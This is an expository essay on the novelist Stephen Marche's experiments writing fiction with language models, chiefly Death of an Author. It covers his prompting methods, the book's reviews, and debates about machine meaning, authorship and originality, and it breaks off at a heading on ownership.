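# Stephen Marche on machine creativity and authorship

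## What has Stephen Marche written and made with language models?

Stephen Marche (born 1976) is a Canadian novelist and essayist who has used computers to help make fiction since 2017 and has written about how this affects authorship. His largest work with AI is *Death of an Author* (2023), a novella-length murder mystery whose text, he says, is 95 percent machine-generated. His other books include the novel *The Hunger of the Wolf* (2015) and *The Next Civil War* (2022), which imagines how the United States might break apart. He holds a doctorate in early modern English drama from the University of Toronto and taught Renaissance drama in New York until 2007, when he left to write full-time. Most of his statements cited here date from 2021 to 2024, and his views may have changed since. This account does not draw on his essays in the New Yorker (April 2021) and the Guardian (April 2026).

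Marche came to the subject as an opponent. In 2012 he wrote "Literature Is Not Data" for the Los Angeles Review of Books, an attack on digital humanities, the academic field that looks for patterns in literature by turning texts into data. In *Literature is Not Data! But Data is a Way to Read*, Alang (2012) summarised Marche as arguing that nobody can understand art this way, and that the attempt differs little from the inhumane rationality of fascism. The essay met a hostile response, including the two rebuttals in *In Defense of Data* (Syme and Selisker, 2012). In May 2023 Marche told the novelist Joanna Penn on her podcast that he did not think his critique had changed at all. While working on it, he had come across things that fascinated him.

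He later became fascinated by the language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, called training data, to predict what comes next. The program predicts the next word of a passage, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts a huge set of internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough training, it can write. A person supplies a prompt, a written instruction, and the program predicts a word, adds it to the text, and repeats. The program usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different result every time, and a writer who dislikes one result can ask for another. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made such programs familiar to the public.

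### The stories of 2017 to 2022

Marche's first computer-assisted story used no language model. In 2015 he asked Adam Hammond, an English professor, and Julian Brooke, a computer scientist, for rules that would let him write "the perfect science fiction story". As Hammond and Brooke (2018) explain in *SciFiQ and "Twinkle, Twinkle"*, they assembled about 4,000 texts, including 50 science fiction stories that Marche had chosen as his favourites, and ran topic modelling, a statistical method for finding groups of words that tend to occur together. They looked for the topics that distinguished Marche's 50 from other science fiction and from fiction in general, and turned these into 14 rules. One rule required a night scene in an intense storm, and another required an escape in a high-tech vehicle with a bed in it.

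Marche then typed his drafts into SciFiQ, a system that scored them on 24 measures, including average sentence length, adverbs per 100 words and female characters' share of the dialogue. A score turned green once it came within half a standard deviation of the average for the 50 stories. He revised until every score except length was green. Wired published "Twinkle Twinkle" in December 2017.

Marche wrote the words, but the rules were also partly human work. Hammond and Brooke say that some topics needed creative interpretation to become usable rules, and that they kept the word clouds from Marche "to preserve the aura of computational objectivity that he craved". Marche gives the machine a bigger part in *I used an algorithm to help me write a story* (2020), an essay for MIT Technology Review. He recalled that two of the rules seemed to contradict each other, since one required a distant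 world and the other a setting on Earth. After months he thought of people on Earth who watch a distant planet through elaborate machines, an idea he said he would never have had by himself. The actual rules conflicted less than he recalled, because they required a foreign planet and one scene on an Earth farm, and the researchers had already suggested a flashback.

The same essay introduced a second story made with SciFiQ, "Krishna and Arjuna", this time based on a collection of robot stories, many of which Marche had not read. He ignored much of the program's advice on style, such as using more adverbs, and worked from the word clouds instead. They hung on his office walls for months before he got the idea of a robot trying to make sense through bursts of language.

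"The Thing on the Phone" (2021), a horror story about a former governor of the Bank of England whose daughter will not give up her phone, was the first of Marche's works in which a machine supplied some of the words. According to the story's headnote in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Marche used Sudowrite, a writing tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and pressed each of the buttons "Wormhole," "Twist," "Character" and "Description" at least once. The headnote gives the computer-generated share as 17.1 percent.

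Marche made "Autotuned Love Story" with bots he built on language models from Cohere, a Canadian company. Some bots imitated writers he admired: Thomas Browne, Eileen Chang, Dickens, Shakespeare, Chekhov, and Hemingway. Others imitated anthologies of love stories and of Chinese nature poetry. He had the bots write on set themes, such as a marketplace or love at first sight, kept the passages he liked, and fed them into Sudowrite to generate more. In the 2022 Literary Hub essay that accompanied the story, he said he could not see why anyone else would want to do the same. A shorter version of the essay, *An AI-Assisted Love Story & the Future of Machine Creativity*, ran on the blog of Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere, which disclosed its investment. In the story, which is brief and nearly plotless, two strangers meet at an umbrella stall in the rain and lose each other.

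### How he made *Death of an Author*

Early in 2023 Jacob Weisberg, head of the audio publisher Pushkin Industries, called Marche and asked him for an AI-generated novel. Marche dated the call to January in his Atlantic essay *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop* (2023), but to February when he spoke on stage in Chicago later that year for a Pushkin podcast. The book was to be about 25,000 words long, 95 percent computer-generated, and good enough to be worth making, since anyone could already get dull text from ChatGPT. Marche wrote it in two months. It came out as an audiobook and ebook on 9 May 2023 under the name Aidan Marchine, which ChatGPT had suggested.

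Marche worked out the plot without a machine, on a long skate with his daughter and a walk with his son. Gus Dupin, a Toronto professor, is invited to the funeral of Peggy Firmin, the famous novelist he studies, who has died of a gunshot on a lonely bridge. Firmin had been working on an AI project with the billionaire Neil Gibson. An AI avatar of her gives the eulogy, and Dupin becomes a suspect. The Varsity's *The robot-written whodunit set on the St. George campus* (2023) traces much of this to a Sherlock Holmes story, "The Problem of Thor Bridge", and Dupin's name to Edgar Allan Poe's detective. Marche borrowed deliberately. He regarded what he was making as derivative, a recombination of existing work, and picked a formulaic genre to make it as derivative as possible.

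Marche ran the writing through three programs, starting with ChatGPT. There he usually generated a paragraph at a time, though dialogue could run to 500 words. He specified grammar as well as content in his prompts. In the recipe he gave Penn, he asks for a paragraph that mixes simple and compound-complex sentences of varying length, then lists five or six adjectives for the style, then gives the information the paragraph must contain.

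He said in Chicago that the result was usually bad and that he pasted it into Sudowrite, where he could shorten, expand or rephrase a selection, or type his own command. He told the program to make almost every passage "more active" or "more conversational", and sometimes more like a named author. If he disliked the output, he refreshed until he got something he liked.

Marche used Cohere for figures of speech because he found ChatGPT's prose functional but lacking in beauty. To get a simile about the smell of coffee, for example, he would give the program other descriptions of that smell and refresh until he got one he wanted: "The smell of coffee was like fog burning off a field." He told Penn that about 15 good examples were enough.

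Readers can compare one passage with its prompt. Marche's Atlantic essay gives a prompt for an article in the style of the Toronto Star, reporting that Peggy Firmin, a Canadian writer, was murdered on August 14 on a bridge on Toronto's Leslie Street Spit, with no witnesses. In the opening chapter, which Wired printed as *AI Wrote 95 Percent of This Murder Mystery*, Dupin reads a matching news item on his phone. Its first paragraph contains all the facts in the prompt, though the item now comes from the broadcaster CP24. The item adds one shot to the right temple, the absence of a gun at the scene, the cyclists who found the body, a career of over forty books, and a statement from Firmin's agent, Beverly Bookman. Neither text shows the drafts in between, so readers can only infer where each addition came from. The wound and the missing gun are clues, and probably came from Marche's plot. "Beverly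 Bookman" is the kind of name that ChatGPT tends to produce, according to Wired's review, *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels* (2023). The prose is convincing newspaper copy, including a dangling modifier in the third paragraph.

Marche had more trouble with style. He first tried to imitate Jim Thompson, his favourite crime writer, and failed, blaming himself for being unable to explain Thompson's irony to a machine. He then tried Raymond Chandler and found that asking for Chandler's style directly worked worst. It produced what he called "a tepid, banal rip-off", with Firmin drawing her last breath in a "city of lost souls". He got better results by having ChatGPT write about a murder scene in the style of Chinese nature poetry, then having Sudowrite make the passage active, then conversational, then like Hemingway. "Raymond Chandler, after all, was not trying to write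 like Raymond Chandler," he wrote. In Chicago he made the same point about Margaret Atwood, on whom he had partly based Firmin, along with his late father. For Firmin's voice, he asked for something like Sylvia Plath meets Philip Roth.

A plausible reason is that an author's name calls up the features that other imitators have overused, while an odd sequence of styles has fewer stock phrases associated with it. But the finding is based on one writer's trials with the software of early 2023, and apart from that single bad sentence he published no comparison of the two methods.

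### What the 95 percent counts

The 5 percent figure comes from Marche and his publisher, and neither has published a count. It seems to be a share of the words, so about 1,250 words of a 25,000-word text would be Marche's. On stage he said he kept this margin so that he could change a character's name without running the whole process again. Pushkin Industries' *Death of an Author* (2023), the publisher's announcement, instead attributes the 5 percent to Marche's crafting of "the story outline and machine prompts". That can hardly be right as a share of the text, since the outline and prompts are not in it.

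Either way, the number leaves out most of what Marche did, including the plot, the characters, the prompts, his choice of styles, and the many results he rejected for each paragraph he kept. Readers cannot check the number from the text alone. In *AI Book review*, the blogger orbific took a flat description of mushrooms on toast for obvious machine prose, then conceded that Marche might have written it himself. Orbific also wanted to see the prompts.

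### What the tools did well and badly

Marche thought the programs were best at mimicry. In the Atlantic essay he called them "shockingly good" at heteroglossia, the critic Mikhail Bakhtin's term for a novel's ability to absorb other kinds of discourse, and he told Penn that no living writer could imitate modes of speech as precisely. He thought the natural AI novel would be something like *Dracula*, which consists of letters, logs and other documents. The first chapter of *Death of an Author* makes use of this ability. Besides the news item, it includes a funeral invitation, a newspaper obituary and a condolence message from Dupin's head of department. The message is so generic that Dupin suspects her of enjoying "the cruelty of boilerplate".

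The programs were weakest at plot. In a Mashable interview that Creative Collaboration reposted in February 2024 as *AI can't replace writers*, Marche said that since 2017 he had never seen an AI produce a halfway decent plot, because the programs only repeat what has come before. They also could not produce double meanings unless he put the second meaning in the instructions. ChatGPT could write only about 600 words at a time, according to Wired's review, and it lost track of small facts from one piece to the next.

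These verdicts are about tools from 2023 and earlier. In *Error Message*, a novelist's look back at early AI fiction, Smith (2026) recalls that around 2021 Sudowrite could not keep a scene consistent, and warns that some techniques from those years no longer work or now work differently.

### Reviews

Marche's website calls *Death of an Author* the first AI-generated novel that The New York Times reviewed. In that review, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Dwight Garner called the book "arguably the first halfway readable AI novel". He found the mystery clever, but the book left him feeling hollow. He compared the prose to a Wikipedia entry and thought most of the figures of speech failed. His example was a simile about the smell of coffee, the same one Marche had cited as a success for Cohere. In another simile, a woman walks away "like a record being put back in its sleeve". The Varsity described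 it as beautiful, while Wired's reviewer thought it was close to nonsense.

Wired's review was the warmest. The reviewer, a novelist who had also worked with language models, called the book the best example yet of what a writer could do with one, but thought the prose sounded more like Dan Brown than Chandler. The reviewer also noticed slips, such as Michael Ondaatje's white hair twice radiating a soft aura, and Dupin seeming not to know a basic fact about the author he has studied for years. A complaint that the word "wifey" is out of character for Dupin is less persuasive. It looks more like something Marche chose than a model's error, because in the published chapter it is the name his estranged wife still has in Dupin's phone.

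In a 2023 Boston Review essay on three AI-assisted novels, the reviewer found the story "fine, if formulaic" and the process groundbreaking, but much preferred Sean Michaels's *Do You Remember Being Born?*, which uses machine text sparingly. Marche claimed the book was compulsively readable, had some beautiful moments, and was far better than the AI-generated titles then on sale on Amazon.

Orbific liked several sentences and asked how much work they had taken compared with writing them directly. Marche told Penn that the process was no easier than ordinary writing. He conceded to Mashable that parts of it went more smoothly, but said that what mattered was what only this technology could do, not saving labour.

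## Does Marche think a language model means anything by what it writes?

From 2021 to 2023 Marche firmly denied that language models are conscious or have a self to express, but he wavered on whether their text means anything, and at times he talked as though the machine had meant something itself. Whether a model is conscious, whether it expresses a self or intention, and whether its text means anything are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. An automatic sign at a railway station is not conscious and intends nothing, yet its announcement of a delay has a meaning, and a passenger can find out whether it is true.

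### Consciousness and the "hard limit"

Marche made his fullest case about consciousness in "The Imitation of Consciousness", an essay that Literary Hub published in June 2021. He argues that language models achieve "the imitation of consciousness, not consciousness itself". He starts from Alan Turing's 1950 paper in the journal *Mind*, which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Marche thought that machines could already win this game, but that winning had not answered the original question.

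Turing spends most of his paper replying to objections. Marche thinks two of them survive, both without any empirical basis: the mystery of consciousness, and extrasensory perception, for which Turing thought there was good evidence. Marche sees no evidence for telepathy, but he takes from the objection the idea that consciousness may have elements that nobody can observe and that nobody could therefore program. "And what you cannot define, you cannot program," he concludes. Turing agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before asking how well a machine could play the imitation game.

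Marche then asks how anyone could test for consciousness. He quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who wrote that without a theory that makes testable predictions, speculation about conscious machines rests on intuition alone. Marche imagines that the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss digital reconstruction of a brain, starts talking. Scientists ask whether it is conscious, and it says yes. When they ask what that is like, it replies that they are conscious too and asks whether they can't describe it themselves. Marche knows of no way to tell this machine from a program following the instruction "act like you're conscious".

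This is a good argument that nobody knows. It doesn't support Marche's flat statement that language models only imitate consciousness, because someone without a test can't rule consciousness out either. He needs a reason why a machine could not be conscious, and he offers one near the end of the essay. In Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), God tells Adam that other creatures have a fixed nature but that Adam may choose his own. Marche argues that people are changeable while algorithms are "fixed instructions", and that "here there is a hard limit". He adds that the limit may exist only in his own thinking.

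The instructions engineers write for a language model mostly set out how to train it. They do not specify what it learns. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, a paper in the philosophy of language, explain this with the word "racket", which can mean a noise or a piece of sports equipment. At the start of training, the model's numerical representations of the word differ only at random from one occurrence to the next. Training then pushes some of them in one direction, because that makes nearby words such as "tennis" and "serve" easier to predict, and others in a different direction, because of words like "din" and "banging". The model ends up with distinct representations for the two senses, though nobody gave it a definition of either.

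So the premise that people cannot program what they cannot define is false of many things language models do. Marche's own essay describes a counterexample, a Google chatbot called Meena. Its developers scored its replies for how sensible and specific they were, and found that the score rose as the model got better at predicting text. They could therefore make the chatbot sound more human without defining what makes a reply sound human.

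Marche's later remarks are also hard to reconcile with "fixed instructions". In autumn 2022 he told The Big Story, a Canadian news podcast, that GPT-3 and similar programs find patterns in vast amounts of language, and that people who use them are making art "you're not in control of". In an Atlantic essay from the same period, quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Really Perform Transformative, Disruptive Miracles?*, he wrote that machine learning has capacities that "transcend human understanding". It is hard to see how anyone could have written such capacities as instructions. Turing had expected something like this. His 1950 paper ends by proposing a machine that learns as a child does, and he remarked that its teacher would often have little idea what was happening inside it.

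Part of the hard limit still holds. The numbers inside a language model usually stop changing when training ends, so a conversation doesn't change the model, though it may change a person. This is a result of how companies run their products, not a limit on machines, because developers can resume training when they like. But Pico meant choosing what to become, not just changing, and a pattern that a model picks up in training is not a choice in that sense.

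Marche could repair his premise by talking about training instead of programming. Engineers need a score to train towards, and nobody has a score for consciousness. That would show that nobody can deliberately train a model to be conscious, but not that consciousness could never arise as a by-product, as the two senses of "racket" did. His remaining argument is that nobody can tell whether a model is conscious.

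By May 2023 Marche was relying on a simpler argument. Talking to Penn, he compared ChatGPT to a pocket calculator or a thesaurus, and said that it was "not a superhuman consciousness" and that "you don't feel bad turning it off". Not feeling bad is an intuition, and Koch thought intuition was all anyone had to go on. In the Atlantic that month, Marche called linguistic AI "a fundamentally mysterious tool".

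### Intention and the self

Marche calls making art with models that generate text or images "creative AI". In the 2022 Literary Hub essay that accompanied "Autotuned Love Story", he wrote that it is not "a voice" or "an expression of a self" but a recombination of other identities. He thought this was its most exciting promise because, in his view, contemporary art values identity above everything else, and creative AI takes identity out of the process. He disowned the story too, saying, "I built it but it's not my love story."

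A year later he emphasized the person behind the text much more. When people go to artistic language, he told Penn, "they go there to feel a human being behind it", and he was sure this would not change. He called *Death of an Author* "very much a work of my intentionality". On stage in Chicago for the Pushkin Industries podcast, he said the book was "one hundred percent me", except that he hadn't written the words. He also said he would never use ChatGPT for a magazine piece or a novel he was working on. He said essay readers want a human being to tell them what he or she thinks and feels, which generative AI cannot do.

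The machine has no self in any of these statements, but they differ on whether the person using it shows up in the result. Some of the difference may come from how Marche made the two works. He assembled the love story from bots that imitated other writers, but planned the murder mystery himself.

Marche had already suggested in his 2021 essay that the intention might come from the person using the software. He retells an old joke about prisoners who have heard every joke so often that they just call out numbers, and he expected something similar to happen to writing. A businesswoman would tell her software what a letter had to say, select "urgent" and "friendly", and send the result to employees who would read it as a series of pushed buttons. Originality would then take the form of "not expression but intention".

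Marche concludes from his experience of using the machine that it doesn't intend anything. Stone and Stojnić give more technical reasons for doubting that it does. On the account that many philosophers take from Paul Grice, a speaker who means something intends to affect the hearer's state of mind, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that are rated highly by a scoring model, which they build from the preferences of paid raters. This model scores wordings and need not favour any particular message. It might, for example, reward any reply that begins with "yes". Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, however, whom Stone and Stojnić criticise, hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires.

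### What he says about meaning

Marche moves between two senses of "meaning" without marking the change: what a sentence means and what a speaker means by it. Stone and Stojnić illustrate the difference with a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", intended for the doctor's child. The doctor did not mean to tell the nurse anything, but the nurse still received a meaningful sentence and can reasonably claim to have followed it.

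In 2021 Marche wrote, "It is the network that gives meaning, not the expression." The line follows a passage on Shaw's *Pygmalion*, in which Eliza Doolittle says that the difference between a lady and a flower girl lies in how people treat her. Marche doesn't define the network, but he seems to mean the people and systems that a text passes through. Gunkel takes a similar position in *Does Writing have a Future?*, where he draws on Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author" to argue that readers make the meaning of every text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Gunkel is thinking of how readers interpret a text and Marche of how people treat it, but on both views a text can have meaning even if nobody meant anything by it.

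By 2022 Marche was finding meaning in the text itself. He told The Big Story that the programs sometimes produced nonsense, but often produced things that were "completely meaningful and eerie". He said that soon, "just because something talks in a meaningful way doesn't mean it's a human being". This is his clearest statement that language can be meaningful with no person behind it. He wrote that "Autotuned Love Story" had "something true and moving in it" which he recognised but couldn't place.

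In 2023 Marche began to talk about a speaker behind the text. He told Penn that he had "got an alien to write a novella". He said that most of the process was just him controlling a machine, but that the moments when "I felt the alien meant something" were extraordinary. In Chicago he estimated that there were about twenty such moments, roughly one for every 1,250 words of the book, and said that he felt a "new presence" during them. He compared this to Go players watching AI programs play each other, which he had heard was like listening to an alien make music.

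Marche's remark about the alien was probably a description of what it was like to read the output. Taken literally, it would imply that the machine had intentions, but he described the alien's meaning as something he felt, and in the same interview he compared the program to a thesaurus.

### The "Kubla Khan" test

The experiment that convinced Marche of the technology's power also produced a text with no speaker behind it. While writing a magazine article about GPT-3, he asked Sudowrite to finish "Kubla Khan", the poem that Samuel Taylor Coleridge left incomplete. In 2022 he told The Big Story that the result was completely consistent with Coleridge, and that anyone would believe him if he said Coleridge wrote it. In the 2023 conversation with Penn, he called it his "aha moment". He said in the Chicago interview that it had taken about a second, and that it was how he knew AI was going to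 take off.

This was an informal test. Marche was the only judge, he knew where the lines came from, and he quoted none of them in the interviews. GPT-3's training data almost certainly included the poem and a good deal of writing about it. At most, the result shows that a program can write lines that a well-read person would accept as Coleridge's, though Coleridge intended none of them. It doesn't show how Coleridge would have ended the poem. Marche suggested to Penn that the technology could be used for "recovering lost texts", giving Jane Austen's unfinished novels as an example. He claimed too much, because a model can write an ending in Austen's style but has no access to the one she had in mind.

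"Kubla Khan" is also an odd poem to choose for a question about intention. Coleridge says in his preface that the lines came to him in a dream, without conscious effort, and that the poem is what remains of them. Readers haven't generally concluded from this that the poem is meaningless.

### What gives a sentence its meaning?

One sentence from *Death of an Author* is a useful test case. The AI avatar of the dead novelist, Peggy Firmin, explains her pacifism by saying that she was supposed to fly bombers and push a button that would end the world, but could never have brought herself to push it. She continues, "Human beings cannot stop making buttons, and once we've made them ..."

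Marche told the Chicago audience that he thought the prompt behind the sentence had asked for the character to reminisce and to reflect philosophically on the difference between AI and being a fighter pilot. The sentence appeared as he refreshed the output. He had not thought of it himself, but he said, "I made it, and I authorized it too."

In one family of theories, an author's intention fixes what a text means. In the extreme version, "the apple is red" means that the banana is yellow if the author intends it to. In more modest versions, the intention counts only if the words can bear that meaning. Vlaad (2025), in *Texts Without Authors*, a philosophy paper that uses Marche's novella as an example, rejects all such theories for AI-generated work because such work has no author. The model has no intentions, and the person who writes the prompt neither produces the text nor knows in advance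 what it will say. Vlaad compares this person to a photographer who finds rocks that happen to spell out a verse of Shakespeare. The photographer can present the verse to the public as a text, but did not write it.

That comparison doesn't suit Marche very well, because he asked for a speech on a particular subject, read the result, and chose to keep it. An executive who signs a letter that an assistant drafted means what the letter says, and Marche could have meant the sentence about buttons in the same way. But he told the audience how he got the sentence, not what he took it to mean, so a reader who wants to interpret it by his intention has little evidence of what that was.

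Stone and Stojnić hold that the conventions of a language are enough to give a chatbot's words meaning. On their account, marks count as an English word when the process that produced them selected that word and a chain of earlier uses connects them to the word's origin. A chatbot's words have this connection through its training data, but "Spain" scratched in the sand by waves does not. A word that meets both conditions carries its ordinary meaning, whatever anyone intended. For example, a quiz contestant who means to say "cats" but says that rats belong to the family Felidae has said something false and loses the point. Stone and Stojnić also compare a chatbot to a chess program, whose moves count as chess moves even though it has no intention of following the rules.

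By this standard the sentence means that people keep making buttons and cannot help pushing them. Stone and Stojnić argue that even "them" needs no speaker's intention, because rules of discourse settle what a pronoun refers to. A reader can also dispute the claim, perhaps by citing Firmin, who refused to push one. Some critics of AI reject this approach. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2021 that when only one side of an exchange means anything, the apparent meaning of the other side's words is an illusion. Stone and Stojnić reply that the meaning of the nurse's message would then be an illusion too. This is a persuasive defence of literal meaning, but a reader can't tell from conventions alone whether the buttons stand for technology in general.

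Vlaad prefers a theory in which a text means whatever a well-informed audience would most reasonably suppose an ideal author, with complete command of the language, had meant by it. This rules out some readings, such as *Animal Farm* as an allegory of the 2016 American election. It also lets readers consider how a work was made. Here an AI avatar says "we" when talking about humans, and the book's maker got the line by pressing buttons until he liked the result, so an ideal author would have meant the irony.

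Vlaad argues that conventions cannot account for this kind of meaning, which depends on the work as a whole. But some conventionalists think context also contributes to meaning, and Vlaad mentions their view without answering it separately. Another drawback of the imagined author is that he never makes mistakes. Firmin says that she could not press the button and then that nobody can stop pressing buttons. This could be irony, or the program could have contradicted her earlier statement by accident, but a reader who assumes a masterful author will always choose irony.

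Even so, the theory of an imagined author fits Marche best. He thinks readers of art want "the sense of an intended personality behind language", and about twenty times he had that sense himself, from sentences he knew he had not thought of. Conventions explain why those sentences made sense to him, but not why he felt a presence behind them. His own intention explains why he kept them, but they struck him because he would never have written them. As the first reader of the output, he imagined an author for it, which he called an alien. He might not welcome the theory, though, because he expects readers to go on looking for a human being behind the words, and on Vlaad's account an imaginary one would be enough.

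## What does Marche think the human author still does, and who owns the result?

Marche thinks an author who works with a language model becomes a curator who plans the work, specifies its style, picks the good sentences and cuts the rest. "It's curatorial," he told Penn in May 2023, when she asked whether writers would now be more like directors. He also thinks this curation makes *Death of an Author* his. Under American copyright law as it stood in 2026, he probably owns much of the book's plot and arrangement, but few of its sentences.

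### The author as curator

In the Atlantic essay, Marche gave three reasons for thinking his book was better than other AI-generated titles. He had an elaborate plan, he knew the technology well, and, "by far most important", he knew what good writing looks like. He said he learned the history of style during his doctorate, when his department made him read everything major in English literature from 900 AD onwards. This meant he could ask for a passage that sounded like Dickens and then filter it through Hemingway. He told Penn that prompts have to be very specific, and that few people who set out to write a novel understand what they want. He also said that great writers differ from good ones in what they cut and in "recognizing what's good when you see it", and not necessarily in their output.

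Marche's account suggests that judging sentences mattered more than describing them, though his failure with Jim Thompson shows that description mattered too. He said all the best lines came from Cohere, where he didn't have to explain what made a line good. There he relied entirely on his own taste, which reviewers did not always share.

### Hip-hop producers and photographers

Marche's favourite comparison is with hip-hop. In Literary Hub in 2022, he described the best early DJs as archivists who made "raids on the past". Kool Herc used two turntables to isolate and repeat the break, the best few bars of a funk record. DJs shaped their techniques around audience reactions. A year later, in the Atlantic, he added that a hip-hop producer doesn't need to play the drums but does need to know the whole history of beats and hooks.

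This is good support for the idea that knowing older work is a skill, and that people can make something new from recordings they didn't perform. But a producer has more control than Marche did, because he chooses a particular bar from a record and knows what it will sound like. Marche could put Hemingway's name in a command, but he couldn't tell which texts had shaped the sentence that came back.

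Marche uses photography to answer the complaint that pressing a button can't be art. In 2022 he told The Big Story that the difference between him pushing the button on a camera and Annie Leibovitz pushing it was "absolutely enormous". In the Atlantic he argued that photographers still needed a painter's understanding of form, colour and framing.

Marche then wrote that the analogy with photography "is imprecise". People say that the photographer Gered Mankowitz used a Hasselblad to take a picture, not that the camera took it, but Marche thought it would be inaccurate to say that Stephen Marche wrote *Death of an Author*. The verb may be part of the trouble, because writing a book normally includes coming up with its sentences, whereas taking a photograph has never meant drawing the image by hand. When Penn told him that some people who make AI images call their work "synthography", Marche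 said "That's not bad" and agreed that the practice needed a new word.

### How many choices did he make?

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) rejects the comparison with photography. He argues that art results from "making a lot of choices". A 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt takes about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one writer, which is derivative. Photography became an art once people realised how many choices a camera gave them, and Chiang doubts that a text box offers anything comparable.

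Chiang allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, revising them repeatedly, to produce 20 for an exhibition. Chiang thinks someone with such fine control could deserve to be called an artist. He also imagines a program that needs 100,000 words of prompts to produce a 100,000-word novel. Its user could "perhaps deserve to be called the author", though Chiang doubts that companies want to sell anything so laborious.

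Judged only by the number of choices he made, Marche is much nearer to Miller than to someone who types a request and accepts the answer. By Chiang's count, a 25,000-word book needs about 25,000 choices. Marche hasn't published all his prompts, but the one for the newspaper report of Firmin's murder is 37 words long. If he wrote a prompt of that length for every 100 words of the book, he typed about 9,000 words of prompts, more than one for every three words of text. If each prompt covered 300 words, he typed about 3,000, or one for every eight. Both ratios are far above the one in a hundred in Chiang's example, and neither includes the commands Marche gave Sudowrite or the versions he rejected.

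Chiang also thinks that the many small decisions made in carrying out a work matter as much as the few large ones made in conceiving it. Marche made nearly all the large decisions and many about paragraphs, but far fewer about individual words. This was partly because his commission required 95 percent of the text to come from a machine. He couldn't rewrite every weak phrase by hand, as a novelist normally would, and often had to prompt the program again. By Chiang's standard, he deserves full credit for the story and partial credit for the prose.

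Counting choices is a crude way to measure art. Marche told The Big Story that more than a century ago Marcel Duchamp signed a urinal and put it in a museum, which required very few choices. But people read a murder mystery differently from how they look at Duchamp's urinal, and Chiang doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with an equivalent one and keep it as entertaining. Marche evidently agreed, since he kept refreshing the screen to get a better simile.

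### Originality

Marche's view of originality starts from Alan Turing's reply to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". In his 2021 essay for Literary Hub, Marche says Turing replied that what people consider original is almost always a recombination of existing things, and he calls Turing "obviously correct". Turing was more cautious than Marche suggests, and asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from what others had taught them.

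Marche has also cited the "three per cent rule" of the fashion designer Virgil Abloh, who held that changing an existing design by about three percent was enough to make something new. Marche's five percent of *Death of an Author* would exceed that, but the rule fits his case badly because Abloh was talking about altering a known object, such as a shoe, and Marche had no finished book to alter.

By 2023 Marche was telling writers who feared for human originality that they were too late. In the Atlantic he called the present the most derivative period since the Industrial Revolution. The ten highest-grossing films of 2022 were all sequels or reboots, older "catalog" music had grown to 70 percent of the American market in 2021, and literary novelists were still writing the social realism of the 1950s. These figures measure what people buy and play more than what artists make. And "catalog"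 means anything released more than 18 months earlier, so it includes a good deal of fairly recent music.

Marche also suggests that AI may offer a way out of formula because it is openly derivative. When Herc repeated the good part of a hit record at his sister's party in the Bronx in August 1973, he was doing the most derivative thing possible and also inventing a new kind of music. Marche made a similar claim for his own book, telling The Varsity that it was derivative but would "probably be the most original book published this year".

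The example shows that artists can be original with derivative material, but not that such material makes them original. Herc was original because he did something with records that nobody had done before. In 2022 Marche had proposed that artists should not use AI "to make art that people could make otherwise", and a murder mystery in roughly the manner of Raymond Chandler does poorly on that test. The book was new mostly in how he made it. He conceded something like this to Penn when he said that the art form was still at a "cannibalization stage" and that people were using it to write novels and short stories because nobody yet knew what it was for.

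In *Why AI Is Incorrigibly Didactic*, an Atlantic essay, the critic Adam Kirsch (2026) denies that recombination is enough. He argues that everyone who uses language follows conventions, but people can also say things in ways nobody has heard before, because they can draw on their experience of reality, which language never exhausts. A language model has only the language, so in its case, Kirsch writes, "It's conventions all the way down."

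Kirsch tested this by asking ChatGPT for stories. One was about a city called Vey, built over a giant clock whose keeper controls the flow of time. He had the program retell it in a more literary style and then in a Regency manner. The sentences grew more complex and noble families appeared, but the story kept its moral about how easily people give up their freedom. Other requests produced stories about a frog who solves a mystery by listening and a lighthouse keeper who turns down a reward.

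This is fair evidence about what the program does with short instructions, which Marche also thinks produce poor work, but weaker evidence about a novelist who plans a book and rejects most of the program's output. Kirsch also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no experience of style. This proves little because, by his own account, the program repeats the kind of thing people say.

Marche can accept much of Kirsch's argument and reply that he supplied the experience himself. He based Firmin partly on his late father, and he drew on his own life and reading to judge every passage. But he most prized the sentences he would never have thought of. If any of those were really new, Kirsch is wrong that new uses of language have to start from experience. Kirsch could still be right if Marche only mistook them for new, and neither man offers a way to tell which is the case.

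Kirsch also compares AI to photography, but he identifies with the painters, while Marche identifies with the photographers. Once cameras could record what things looked like, painters were free to invent Impressionism and Cubism, and Kirsch hopes that AI will free writers in the same way.

### Aidan Marchine

At first Marche wanted to publish *Death of an Author* under his own name. After going back and forth, he asked ChatGPT for a pseudonym for a collaboration between himself and "transformer-based artificial intelligence". The chatbot combined "Marche" and "machine" into Aidan Marchine. "I wish I'd thought of it myself," he wrote.

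In *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, Wired's reviewer objected to Marche telling the New York Times "I didn't create the words", calling it a missed opportunity and a "renunciation of authorship". The reviewer argued that choosing one output over another is a human decision, much like Duchamp's or Andy Warhol's reframing of existing objects. In the reviewer's view, crediting the machine with creativity makes the book look like a gimmick and helps those who say such work deserves no copyright. The reviewer preferred to compare the book with literary "supercuts", which are assembled entirely from found language, and had written one from the nature descriptions in 300 novels.

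The reviewer is right that Marche did more than the phrase "a machine wrote it" suggests. But the pen name is also a fair label, since readers can see from it that a person and a machine both contributed. Unlike someone who makes a supercut, Marche can't say where each sentence came from or who first wrote it.

### Who owns *Death of an Author*?

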